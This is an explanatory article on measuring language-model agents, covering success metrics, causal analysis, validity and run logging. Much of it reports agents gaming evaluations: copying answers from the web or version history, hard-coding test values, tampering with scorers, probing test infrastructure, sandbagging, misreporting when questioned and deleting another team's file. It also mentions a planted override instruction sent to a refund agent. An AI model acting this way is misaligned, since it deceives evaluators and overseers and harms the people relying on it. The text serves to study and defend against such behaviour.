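# Measuring what language-model agents do in interactive environments

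## What an agent evaluation consists of

A language-model agent is a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, combined with software that lets it act over many steps. Such agents fix code, place orders on websites and answer customers. In an agent evaluation, testers give an agent a task in some environment, let it work, and check whether it succeeded. The result is usually a success rate, the share of runs that passed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, note that these scores now influence decisions about release, funding and deployment.

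A success rate leaves out most of what happened during an agent's runs. Researchers have therefore begun to measure what agents do before reaching a result, what they react to in their environment, and which event causes the result. The methods come partly from software engineering, where engineers have long recorded and replayed program runs, and partly from experimental science.

### One run of a refund agent

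Suppose an airline puts an agent on its support chat. The agent must look up a customer's booking, apply a written policy, and grant or refuse a refund. The policy allows a refund if the customer bought the ticket within the last 24 hours, if the airline cancelled the flight, or if the ticket is in business class. One run goes like this:

1. A customer writes that she can no longer travel and wants her money back.
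2. The agent asks for her booking reference and looks it up. The database returns an economy ticket, bought four days ago for $240, on a flight that is due to leave on time.
3. The agent explains that the policy rules out a refund.
4. The customer replies that the airline has cancelled the flight, and that someone on the phone promised her the money.
5. The agent apologises, issues a refund of $240 and confirms it.

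The agent should have refused, so the run is a failure. The example is similar to but simpler than the tasks in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether agents can deal with people while following a company's rules.

Several pieces of software took part in this run. The model takes in text and produces text, and by itself it cannot open a booking. The scaffold is everything wrapped around the model so that it can act: here a prompt containing the refund policy, tools for finding bookings and issuing refunds, a memory of the conversation, and a loop that executes whatever tool the model calls for and feeds back the result. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, sets out one pass through such a loop. The software collects an observation and fetches any relevant memory, the model proposes an action, a validation step checks the proposal, and the software executes it and updates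 the memory. Xu argues for evaluating this whole system and not the model alone, because long tasks with real tools bring out failures that question-and-answer tests miss. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, the company takes the same view: a score belongs to a model and a scaffold working together. (Anthropic's other name for a scaffold is "agent harness", which is easy to confuse with the harness described below.)

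The environment is what the agent acts on, here the booking database and the customer. In a test, a second language model usually plays the customer, with instructions about who she is and what she wants. This model also makes mistakes. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, reports that the simulated customers in the original retail tasks had an error rate of 40% and a critical error rate of 12%. In a new set of telecom tasks, where a mock phone limits what the customer can do and see, the rates were 16% and 6%.

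The harness is the software that runs the test. It loads a fresh copy of the database, starts the agent, records the run and passes the result to the grader. The fresh copy matters because anything left over from an earlier run may help or hinder the next one.

The grader determines whether the run succeeded. It may be a rule, a suite of software tests or another language model. Yao and colleagues' grader compares the database at the end of the conversation with a goal state that annotators prepared in advance. In the run above, the final database contains a refund that is not in the goal state, so the grader marks the run as a failure.

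### What a pass or a fail leaves out

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, writes a run of this kind as a trajectory:

[s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

- sₖ is the state the agent decides from at step k: the prompt, the tool descriptions and the full message history. The sequence opens with the starting state, s₀.
- aₖ is the action at step k, such as a tool call or a message to the customer. The agent draws it at random from a probability distribution, aₖ ~ π(· | sₖ). Researchers call π the agent's policy, which has nothing to do with the airline's refund policy.
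- oₖ is the observation that comes back, such as the booking record.
- y is the outcome score, a number between 0 and 1 that the grader computes from the run. Where the grader only passes or fails, y is 1 or 0.

Because the agent draws its actions, the same state can lead to a refusal in one run and a refund in the next.

In this notation, the state is what the agent can observe. The agent sees the database only through its tools, but a grader can inspect it directly. In an example from Anthropic, an agent ends by telling a customer that her flight is booked. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, regardless of what the agent wrote.

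Reducing the trajectory to y discards the actions a and observations o. Two failed runs then look alike even if one agent refunded $240 to the right customer and the other refunded ten bookings belonging to other customers. Passing runs can also differ. A grader that checks only the final database passes an agent that reads the policy, refuses and explains why, but it also passes one that fails to find the booking and gives up, because both leave the database unchanged.

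Testers can add checks to the grader. Barres and colleagues list five kinds: comparing databases, testing specific conditions in the final state, judging the conversation against a plain-language description, checking that the agent gave the customer certain information, and checking that the expected actions occur in the trajectory. Anthropic's sketch of a grader for a refund task combines several of these. The agent must verify the customer's identity, the refund must not exceed $100, the conversation must finish within ten turns, and a model judge must find the agent's tone empathetic. But agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not think of, and a grader that requires one particular route will fail them. Anthropic therefore advises grading mostly what the agent produced, and reading transcripts to find out how it got there.

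Four environments come up repeatedly in this field:

- ALFWorld is a simulated household, described in text, in which Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, set six types of task, such as heating an object and putting it in a given place, with 134 test tasks in rooms the agent has not seen before.
- τ-bench covers customer service for an airline and a shop. With Sierra's *τ³-Bench* the company behind it corrected many of the original tasks in 2026, and reported that text agents using step-by-step reasoning reach about 85%.
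- *SWE-bench* (2023) consists of 2,294 real problem reports from 12 Python code repositories, which the agent must resolve by editing the code. The best model solved 1.96% of them in 2023; by early 2026, according to Anthropic, leading models passed more than 80% of SWE-bench Verified, a later version.
- *WebArena* (2023) is a set of self-hosted websites with 812 tasks, graded on whether the agent achieved the goal and not on whether it clicked in a particular order. The experiments for *Environment Maps* (2026) used five of these sites, among them an online shop, a discussion forum and a map.

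ALFWorld also measures partial success, which a pass-or-fail score leaves out. Besides recording whether the agent completed each task, Shridhar and colleagues counted how many of the task's conditions it met. An agent told to put a hot potato on the countertop gets a third of the credit if it puts a cold one there. In unfamiliar rooms, their agent completed 10% of tasks but met 20% of the conditions.

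### Success rate, pass@k and pass^k

Since the same agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next, testers run each task several times. Two measures then go beyond the plain success rate. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent runs of the same task succeeds. pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the probability that all k succeed. If each run of a task succeeds with probability p, then for that task

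pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

The chance that at least one of k runs succeeds (pass@k) rises with k, while the chance that all k succeed (pass^k) falls. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time passes three runs in a row with probability 0.75³, or about 42%. pass@k suits a programmer who can try several proposed fixes and keep the one that works. An airline's customer-service agent gets one attempt per customer and needs to be right each time, so pass^k is more relevant.

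Two agents with the same success rate can have very different values of pass^k. Suppose both succeed in 80% of runs on a set of ten tasks:

| Agent | Success rate | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always solves 8 tasks, never the other 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B: solves every task with probability 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.9997 | 0.33 |

An airline could deploy agent A quite safely by identifying the two kinds of request it fails and sending those to a human. Agent B can fail on any kind of request, and five customers with the same problem will all get the right answer only a third of the time. An evaluator can hardly distinguish the two agents from a single run per task, because each is expected to pass about eight tasks out of ten.

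In practice nobody knows p, and testers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If a task had n runs and c of them passed, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run passed. The benchmark's pass^k is the average of this figure over all tasks, and n must be at least k. Kirgis and colleagues use this estimator, which is unbiased: over many repetitions it averages out at the true value.

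Raising the observed share c/n to the power k does not have this property. With ten runs per task for agent B, a task with ten passes contributes 1 to the average, one with nine contributes C(9,5)/C(10,5) = 126/252 = 0.50, and one with eight contributes 56/252 = 0.22. Weighted by how often each count comes up, the contributions average 0.33, which is correct. Raising each task's observed share to the fifth power would instead give an average of about 0.41, overstating the agent's reliability. For pass@k, by contrast, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that plugging the observed rate into the formula gives a consistent underestimate. The remedy is again to count groups of runs, with 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

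Evaluators should also compute pass^k separately for each task. Raising the overall success rate of 0.80 to the fifth power gives 0.33 for both agents, which is badly wrong for agent A. Descriptions of the measure are sometimes loose. Barres and colleagues at one point describe pass^k as the fraction of k independent runs that succeed, which is the success rate.

### Three questions about behaviour

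Better statistics on y do not explain the failed refund. The airline's engineers might ask what the agent did, what it was responding to, and which event produced the refund. Answering these questions requires different kinds of evidence.

A good record establishes what the agent did. The transcript shows that the agent looked up the booking, refused the request, and then agreed to it. The tool calls show the amount, and the database shows that the money was sent.

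A tester cannot tell from the same record what the agent was responding to. The customer's second message contained a false claim about a cancelled flight, an appeal to an earlier promise, and a repeated request, any of which might have influenced the agent. To separate them, a tester has to change one and keep the rest. For example, the tester could run the conversation many times with and without the claim about the cancellation, and compare how often the agent issues the refund. A deliberate change to one part of a run is called an intervention. Barres and colleagues made one on a larger scale. They ran their telecom tasks in the normal way, with the agent guiding a customer through the repair, and again with the agent controlling all the tools itself. Success on a single attempt was around 20% lower when the agent had to work through a customer, which suggests that much of the difficulty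 lay in communication and coordination.

Which event produced the outcome is a question about one run, whereas the agent's responsiveness to claims or promises is a tendency that shows over many runs. Shah discusses a support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and refund the customer. The agent finds the order, decides on a refund, issues it and sends the customer a courteous closing message. The call to the refund tool only carried out a decision the agent had already made. Shah tests a step by having the agent choose again from that point and seeing whether the outcome changes.

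### Structural causal models and the do() operation

The reason records fall short here has a precise form. A structural causal model is a graph of variables, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and an equation that gives each variable's value from its direct causes plus some random noise. Take three variables for the refund agent, with invented numbers:

- D is whether the customer's request is difficult. Half of requests are.
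- R is whether the agent re-reads the refund policy before deciding. It depends on D: the agent re-reads in 80% of difficult cases and 20% of easy ones.
- Y is whether the decision is correct. It depends on both D and R, as follows:

| | Agent re-reads | Agent does not re-read |
|---|---|---|
| Easy request | 95% correct | 90% correct |
| Difficult request | 60% correct | 40% correct |

Re-reading the policy helps with both kinds of request. But an engineer who only compares recorded runs will find that the agent was right in 67% of runs where it re-read the policy (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95%) and 80% of runs where it did not (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 90%). Re-reading looks harmful because the agent does it mostly on hard requests.

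The do() operation, from computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, describes what happens when someone sets a variable from outside. Computing do(R = 1) means replacing the equation for R with the constant 1 and leaving the other equations unchanged. This removes the arrow from D to R, so the agent re-reads in both easy and difficult cases. It is then right in 77.5% of runs (0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 95%), compared with 65% under do(R = 0). Re-reading therefore raises accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, although it appeared from the records to lower accuracy by 13.

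Records can sometimes give the right answer without an intervention. If the engineer had also recorded D, comparing easy cases only with easy cases, and difficult cases only with difficult ones, would have recovered the 12.5 points. This works only if D is the only common cause of R and Y, which the records cannot establish. The customer's tone, for example, might also affect both. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise against making causal claims from logs without an experiment or something close to one.

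Agents are easier to experiment on than most subjects. In Shah's treatment, the states, actions and observations of a run are the variables of a structural causal model, and the language model is the mechanism that produces each action. A tester can set any of these variables and rerun the agent from that point as many times as the budget allows, which nobody can do with a human employee. The result is a distribution over outcomes because the agent samples its later actions anew in each run.

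### Internal and external validity

A carefully run test may still measure the wrong thing, or something that does not matter outside the test. Kirgis and colleagues distinguish these two problems using a pair of terms from Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley's 1963 textbook on experimental design.

A test has internal validity if its score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. The database grader that passes an agent for giving up lacks internal validity. So does a task whose official answer contradicts the written policy, because a capable agent will fail it by following the policy. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench.

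External validity is whether a test's results carry over to real use. An agent that handles refunds very well when customers type clearly may do much worse on the telephone. Sierra tested voice agents from three providers on customer-service tasks. The agents completed between 31% and 51% of tasks with clean audio and no interruptions, but 26% to 38% with background noise, poor connections and callers who interrupted.

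The same flaw can threaten either internal or external validity, depending on what the testers set out to measure. Suppose the harness stops the refund agent after ten turns, and some conversations need twelve. If the testers want to measure how well the agent can handle refunds, the limit damages internal validity. If they want to measure how well it does under a ten-turn limit, the score is accurate, and external validity depends on whether the airline will impose the same limit on real customers.

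## Why success rates come out too high or too low

Success rates often lack internal validity. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of logs from public leaderboards, checked their findings against reports from testing organisations, and sorted the problems into a table of threats to validity. Scores come out too high when agents take shortcuts, which are ways to pass the grader without doing what the designers meant to test. Something other than a lack of ability can also stop an agent, which makes its score too low.

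### Passing without solving the task

The simplest shortcut for an agent is to look up the answer. Many benchmarks are published with their solutions, and many agents can search the web. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that some agents looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, and took the official answer from there.

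A coding agent may find the answer in the repository it is working on. Benchmarks like SWE-bench take a bug that programmers have already fixed and restore the code to its state before the fix. If the version history still contains later changes, the agent can read the fix there, which would be impossible with a new bug. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson et al., 2026) cites a count from DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, in which 18–25% of the passes by Claude Opus models on SWE-bench Pro came from the version history.

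A grader can run only a limited number of tests, so an agent can pass them by hard-coding the expected values for the tested cases, leaving the program broken for everything else. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, looked for code that passed the tests without fixing the bug. It found five such cases among 498 tasks attempted by OpenAI's o4-mini. In each, the model had either added logic just for the test cases or removed checks from the existing code.

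An agent that can reach the scoring code may also change it to report a success. Kirgis and colleagues list cases from METR, an independent evaluator. Researchers call all these behaviours reward hacking, and how often it occurs depends heavily on the task. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, METR found it in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and in more than 30% on research engineering tasks. A well-designed harness can prevent tampering from affecting the score. In CAISI's runs of SWE-bench Verified, several models edited the test files, but the scoring system restored the originals before grading.

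### Failing for reasons other than ability

Some tasks are broken, like the airline tasks in τ-bench whose official answers contradict the policy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally misconfigured a cybersecurity task so that no agent could solve it. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the model kept trying to cheat, and set off a security alert when it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. A broken task lowers the score of an agent that follows the rules, and may lead another agent to try a shortcut.

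Missing or faulty tools are a common cause of failure. Kirgis and colleagues cite studies in which tool-use errors accounted for more than 50% of failed tasks, and others in which supplying a missing tool often improved performance by more than 10%. If the refund agent's booking search returns an error, the agent will fail no matter how well it understands the policy.

The benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider can each add instructions, and these may conflict. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, includes an instruction not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes located the information it needed but gave no answer because it was unsure whether it had enough. The grader marked these runs as failures, although an agent slightly more willing to answer would have passed.

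Graders can be too strict. In CORE-Bench, agents have to reproduce the results of published research, and the grader accepts numbers within a certain range. That range was too narrow, and Kirgis and colleagues report that this understated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%. A scoring bug in HCAST, METR's general set of tasks, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%.

Limits on time and tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) cut off agents that were still making progress. When many runs time out, a small gain in efficiency can produce a large gain in accuracy. Kirgis and colleagues also cite work on cybersecurity agents whose performance rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in tokens used, so there was no natural token limit at which to measure their ability.

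Finally, a model may refuse a task or stop engaging without giving a reason, and a pass-or-fail grader scores both as failures. This matters most on tests of dangerous skills, where a low score might reflect caution rather than inability. Kouremetis and colleagues faced a similar problem when the model Grok 4.20, under one set of instructions, ended 18 of 23 tasks within six messages. They left those runs out because scoring them as failures would have made the model look incapable of tasks it had hardly attempted.

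Kirgis and colleagues also describe sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that doing too well on physics questions would bring a penalty, and concluded that it should answer incorrectly.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Many of these problems differ from one evaluation to the next, which makes published scores hard to compare. Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to run many agents through one harness. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service, for a total of 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. Before this, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of the models using the same scaffold. For the other seven, a difference between two models' scores could have come from the scaffolds.

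Kapoor and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 with no reasoning and with high reasoning, and o4-mini at low and high reasoning effort. More reasoning lowered accuracy in most runs. (A "run" here is presumably a whole benchmark, since accuracy is an average over tasks.) Time limits may partly explain the drop, because an agent that thinks longer gets less done before the harness stops it. All three models date from 2025, so the finding may not apply to current ones, but it is a reason not to assume that the highest reasoning setting shows a model at its best.

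Using one harness did not remove every source of error. After paying for a large set of runs on τ-bench's airline tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found through automated log analysis that one scaffold had leaked data to the agent, and they had to discard its results. They also found that some providers replace a model with a different version under the same name without notice. Some services that resell access to models could also, by default, supply versions stored at different numerical precisions, so two testers who report on the same named model may have tested different ones.

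### How often agents cheat

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe how CAISI searched its own past transcripts for cheating. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. A language-model tool flagged suspicious transcripts and people checked each successful case. The resulting rates, published in late 2025, are lower bounds, since the tool may have missed some cases:

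| Benchmark | How the agent passed | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Consulted a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's own version) | Produced the required effect without the intended software vulnerability | 4.8% |

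These averages combine models with very different rates. Five models attempted each of the 498 SWE-bench tasks once. CAISI found five cases of gaming the tests, all by o4-mini, which therefore did so in 1% of its attempts. On Cybench, GPT-5 accounted for three of the successful lookups and o3 for one. Tasks also differ. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks.

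Failed attempts to get round the task were much more common than successful ones. Every model in CAISI's Cybench data tried at least once to guess the answer without solving the puzzle, and none ever guessed correctly. Failed attempts do not inflate a score, but they show that an agent is looking for a way to avoid doing the task.

Kouremetis and colleagues found far more cheating. They gave 22 models from seven providers the 23 medium-difficulty puzzles in Cybench, with web search available, and ran each model once on each puzzle under three sets of instructions. The baseline instructions did not mention cheating. The standard version told the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to look for the answer online or in the test's files. The severe version listed the prohibited actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure. They then audited all 1,518 transcripts.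 The results below leave out Grok 4.20's 23 runs under the standard instructions.

| | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Runs that passed | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Runs that passed with no sign of cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Share of passes that involved cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |

Telling models not to cheat removed most of the cheating with almost no downside, but eight models still had passes that involved cheating under the severe instruction. The kind of cheating also changed. Between the baseline and the severe instruction, runs with improper web searches fell from 161 to 25, while runs in which the agent probed the test's infrastructure rose from 15 to 20.

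Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-percentage-point gap between the baseline score of 41.5% and 26.1% to cheating. That probably overstates how far the baseline score exceeded the models' ability. When the severe instruction stopped most of the cheating, the same 22 models solved 34.4% of the puzzles legitimately, so they must have been able to solve some of the puzzles they had cheated on. By that measure, the baseline score was about 7 points too high.

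### Why the two Cybench rates are so far apart

CAISI's rate for Cybench is 0.3% and the headline rate in *Every Model Cheats* is 37.1%, but they are shares of different things. CAISI divided successful cheating by all runs, and Kouremetis and colleagues divided it by passes only. Their 78 passes with cheating came from 506 baseline runs, which is 15.4%. That is still about 50 times CAISI's rate, and several other differences contribute to it:

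- **Definition.** CAISI counted a run only if a person confirmed that the agent had passed by cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any pass with a sign of cheating in the transcript. An agent that searched for a published solution, found nothing useful and then solved the puzzle itself would count in their figure and not in CAISI's.
- **Internet access.** Both groups' agents could get online, but CAISI's had to do so through general coding tools. The agents in the later study had dedicated tools for searching and reading web pages, and 96.4% of the cheating at baseline involved web search.
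- **Models.** CAISI's transcripts came from models released up to 2025, several of which were much weaker as agents. Only o3 and GPT-5, two of the newer ones, succeeded in finding answers online.
- **Tasks.** CAISI used 40 Cybench puzzles. Kouremetis and colleagues used 23 of medium difficulty, which were hard enough to make a shortcut attractive but within reach of good models.
- **Audit method.** Kouremetis and colleagues found that their model judge overlooked signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. They added a program that searched every transcript for suspicious patterns, had the judge reconsider any disagreements, and sent the unresolved cases to a person.

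Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes to the gap is unknown. AISI's definition of misconduct covers actions that are out of scope or that the rules forbid. At baseline, the agents had a search tool and no rule against using it to find solutions, so it is debatable whether such a search counts as misconduct. Either way, the score becomes a worse measure of hacking ability, because an agent can download a puzzle's answer without being able to solve it.

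A third count, from a 2026 study called Meerkat, lies between the other two. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, Meerkat found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%. It excluded failed runs and counted only confirmed downloads of a published solution or tampering with the tests.

### How uneven inflation reverses a ranking

If shortcuts helped every model equally, scores would be too high but the order would survive. Suppose a model solves a share s of tasks legitimately and passes a share h of the remaining tasks through shortcuts. Its score is then

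s + (1 − s)h.

Suppose model A can solve 50% of tasks without shortcuts and model B can solve 60%. If both also pass 40% of their remaining tasks by using shortcuts, A scores 70% and B scores 76%, so B's lead shrinks from 10 points to 6. If B instead passes only 5% of its remaining tasks this way, it scores 62% and falls behind A, although it is the more capable model.

The data from Kouremetis and colleagues contain real examples. These are the numbers of puzzles, out of 23, for three of their models:

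| Model | Baseline: passed | Baseline: passed without cheating | Standard instruction: passed without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 9 | 12 |

At baseline, Opus 4.8 passed nine more puzzles than Gemini 3.1 Pro and the same number as GPT-5.5. Without the passes that involved cheating, it is one behind Gemini and seven behind GPT-5.5. Because each model attempted each puzzle only once per instruction, Kouremetis and colleagues advise against interpreting differences of four puzzles or fewer. Gemini's one-puzzle lead is therefore noise, but Opus 4.8's loss of a nine-puzzle lead is too large to be noise.

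When told not to cheat, Opus 4.8 solved 20 puzzles legitimately and regained its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro (last column). Under the severe instruction, the two models solved 14 and 9 respectively. Opus 4.8 had evidently been taking shortcuts on puzzles it could solve, although the formula above assumes that models take shortcuts only on puzzles they would otherwise fail. Kouremetis and colleagues recommend reporting the share of tasks passed without cheating alongside the raw score. That share describes what a model did, but it too is a biased measure of ability, because it counts every pass with cheating as a failure. To rank models by ability, a tester should close the shortcut and run those tasks again.

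### Rates in the newest models

In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating on its cybersecurity evaluations had attempted to cheat. There were five models, with 475 runs each, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of runs. AISI saw no clear trend with capability, and neither did Kouremetis and colleagues. AISI concluded that the way developers train a model has a substantial influence on cheating. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to the attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time.

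On 6 December 2026, Cawley (2026) reported for TechRadar, in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat. Such reports are based on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched at the start of that month. The tracker tests 20 models on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

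*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) uses scenarios covering 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. For example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
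|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom models are too large to be chance, but smaller differences are uncertain. For example, the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. The test measures how readily agents misbehave in scenarios that Gray Swan wrote, not how much cheating inflates the scores on any public benchmark.

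Another test gives noticeably different rates for two of the same models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a quick study that its author calls very tentative, put Fable 5.2 at about 10% and Opus 5.5 at about 30% in environments designed to tempt agents into cheating. In one of those environments, Fable's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt mentioned that it was part of a benchmark.

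Other choices by the testers affect cheating rates just as much. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports rates between 0% and 13.9% for 13 somewhat older models on tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments on six leading models in which agents could see their teammates' work. 33% of agents cheated when the shared record was still empty and they knew that passing the visible tests was enough, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. A cheating rate therefore means little without a description of the task, the tools, the instructions and what the agent had already seen.

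### Checking the benchmark itself

Designers can remove many of these faults before anyone runs an agent. In 2025 Yuxuan Zhu, Tengjun Jin and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of guidelines for building benchmarks with trustworthy scores. Kouremetis and colleagues report that applying it to CVE-Bench reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33%. CAISI found its highest rate of cheating on CVE-Bench. The benchmark's developers have since released a version that closes several loopholes, and CAISI planned to adopt it.

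A later audit suggests that such loopholes are widespread. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) identified eight recurring flaws from past cases of reward hacking and turned them into a checklist for designers. They also built BenchJack, a system for auditing benchmarks, and applied it to ten prominent ones. Kouremetis and colleagues note that in most of them an agent could reach a nearly perfect score without solving a single task. Researchers at UC Berkeley also built an agent that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified by making every test report a pass. Both results show what is possible when someone sets out to break a benchmark, but they don't measure how often ordinary agents do so. CAISI's counts of that for SWE-bench Verified were well below 1%.

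Closing loopholes works well where designers know about them. Kouremetis and colleagues report that a more secure environment reduced successful exploits by 87.7% in Thaman's benchmark. CAISI recommends writing clear rules into the task prompt and standardising what agents may do, so that different testers' results are comparable. It also recommends reviewing transcripts, because agents find shortcuts that nobody anticipated. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes. It acknowledges that this slows the work, and that in the worst case cheating can invalidate an evaluation.

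## What to record during a run

A tester who reviews transcripts for shortcuts or faulty tasks can find only what the harness recorded. Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into inputs, execution and outputs, and report that missing context is the most common obstacle to analysing logs. How much of the log a tester needs depends on the question. A tester may be able to tell from the execution alone whether an agent did anything skilful along the way, but also needs the full instructions to decide whether it cheated, because they determine what it was allowed to do.

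### A log of the failed refund

The log below is from the run in which the refund agent wrongly paid out $240. A few details are invented. For each entry, the last column gives a question that nobody could answer without that entry.

| Part of the log | Sample entry | Unanswerable without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: task | Booking K7Q2, economy, $240, bought four days ago. The simulated customer has instructions to insist. | Should the agent have refused? |
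| Inputs: instructions | Benchmark: the refund policy. Scaffold: "Resolve each request in one conversation." Provider: nothing disclosed. | Did another instruction conflict with the policy? |
| Inputs: tools | find_booking (includes flight status), issue_refund | Could the agent have checked whether the flight was cancelled? |
| Inputs: limits | 10 turns, 50,000 tokens | Was the agent about to run out of turns when it gave in? |
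| Inputs: versions and settings | Versions of the model, scaffold and database; temperature 1; simulated date and time | Will next month's run test the same agent? |
| Execution: messages and reasoning | Step 3: the agent refuses, citing the policy. Step 4: the customer mentions a cancellation and a promise. Step 5: the agent apologises. | What happened between the refusal and the refund? |
| Execution: tool calls | Step 2: find_booking(K7Q2). Step 5: issue_refund(K7Q2, 240). | Did the agent look up the flight again before paying? |
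| Execution: results and errors | Step 2: economy, flight on time. Step 5: refund accepted. No errors. | Did the agent have the right information? |
| Execution: environment state | After step 4: no refunds. After step 5: one refund of $240. | Did the payment go through, and only once? |
| Outputs: submission | Final message confirming a refund of $240 | Did the agent describe its actions correctly? |
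| Outputs: grading | Expected refunds: none. Found: one. Rule: exact match. Decision: fail. | Did the agent make the mistake, or did the grader? |

Kirgis and colleagues warn that it can be difficult to reconstruct exactly what instructions an agent saw, because they come from several sources. The best evidence is the raw request that the scaffold sends to the model. UK AISI's *Log Files*, part of the documentation for its open-source harness Inspect, explains that by default Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. Those records are enough to check that the right text is reaching the model, and testers can switch on recording for every call. Even a complete set of requests will not contain instructions that a provider adds on its own servers.

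Limits and settings also affect what a result means. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, list the details they needed before interpreting their own runs of Cybench. The prompt mentioned cybersecurity tasks but not an evaluation. Each agent attempted each of 40 puzzles ten times, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt and no limit on the number of answers it could submit. Without that last detail, a reader could not judge whether a pass might be a lucky guess.

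Testers should keep error messages word for word, because the agent reads them too. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, error messages contained a file path with the word "benchmark", and the model could have inferred from this that it was being tested. According to Dubois and colleagues, researchers discovered this only later. Error messages also help testers distinguish inability from other kinds of failure. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at hacking puzzles by agents based on nine models. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's detector for policy violations in 30%.

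Many logs include the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This reasoning is incomplete evidence of why the model acted, and UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

Graders make mistakes, so Kirgis and colleagues recommend logging the grader's input, its rubric (the written conditions it applies) and its decision. In two of τ-bench's airline tasks, they found that data type errors made the grader reject correct actions. A reader couldn't detect this from the word "fail" alone, but might if the log showed the expected and actual values side by side. When a tester corrects a score in Inspect, the log can keep the original score, who changed it and why.

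### What a replay needs

To find out what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently at step 5, the airline's engineers would have to return it to the exact state it was in after step 4. That state, s₅ in Shah's notation, is everything the agent had in its context at that point.

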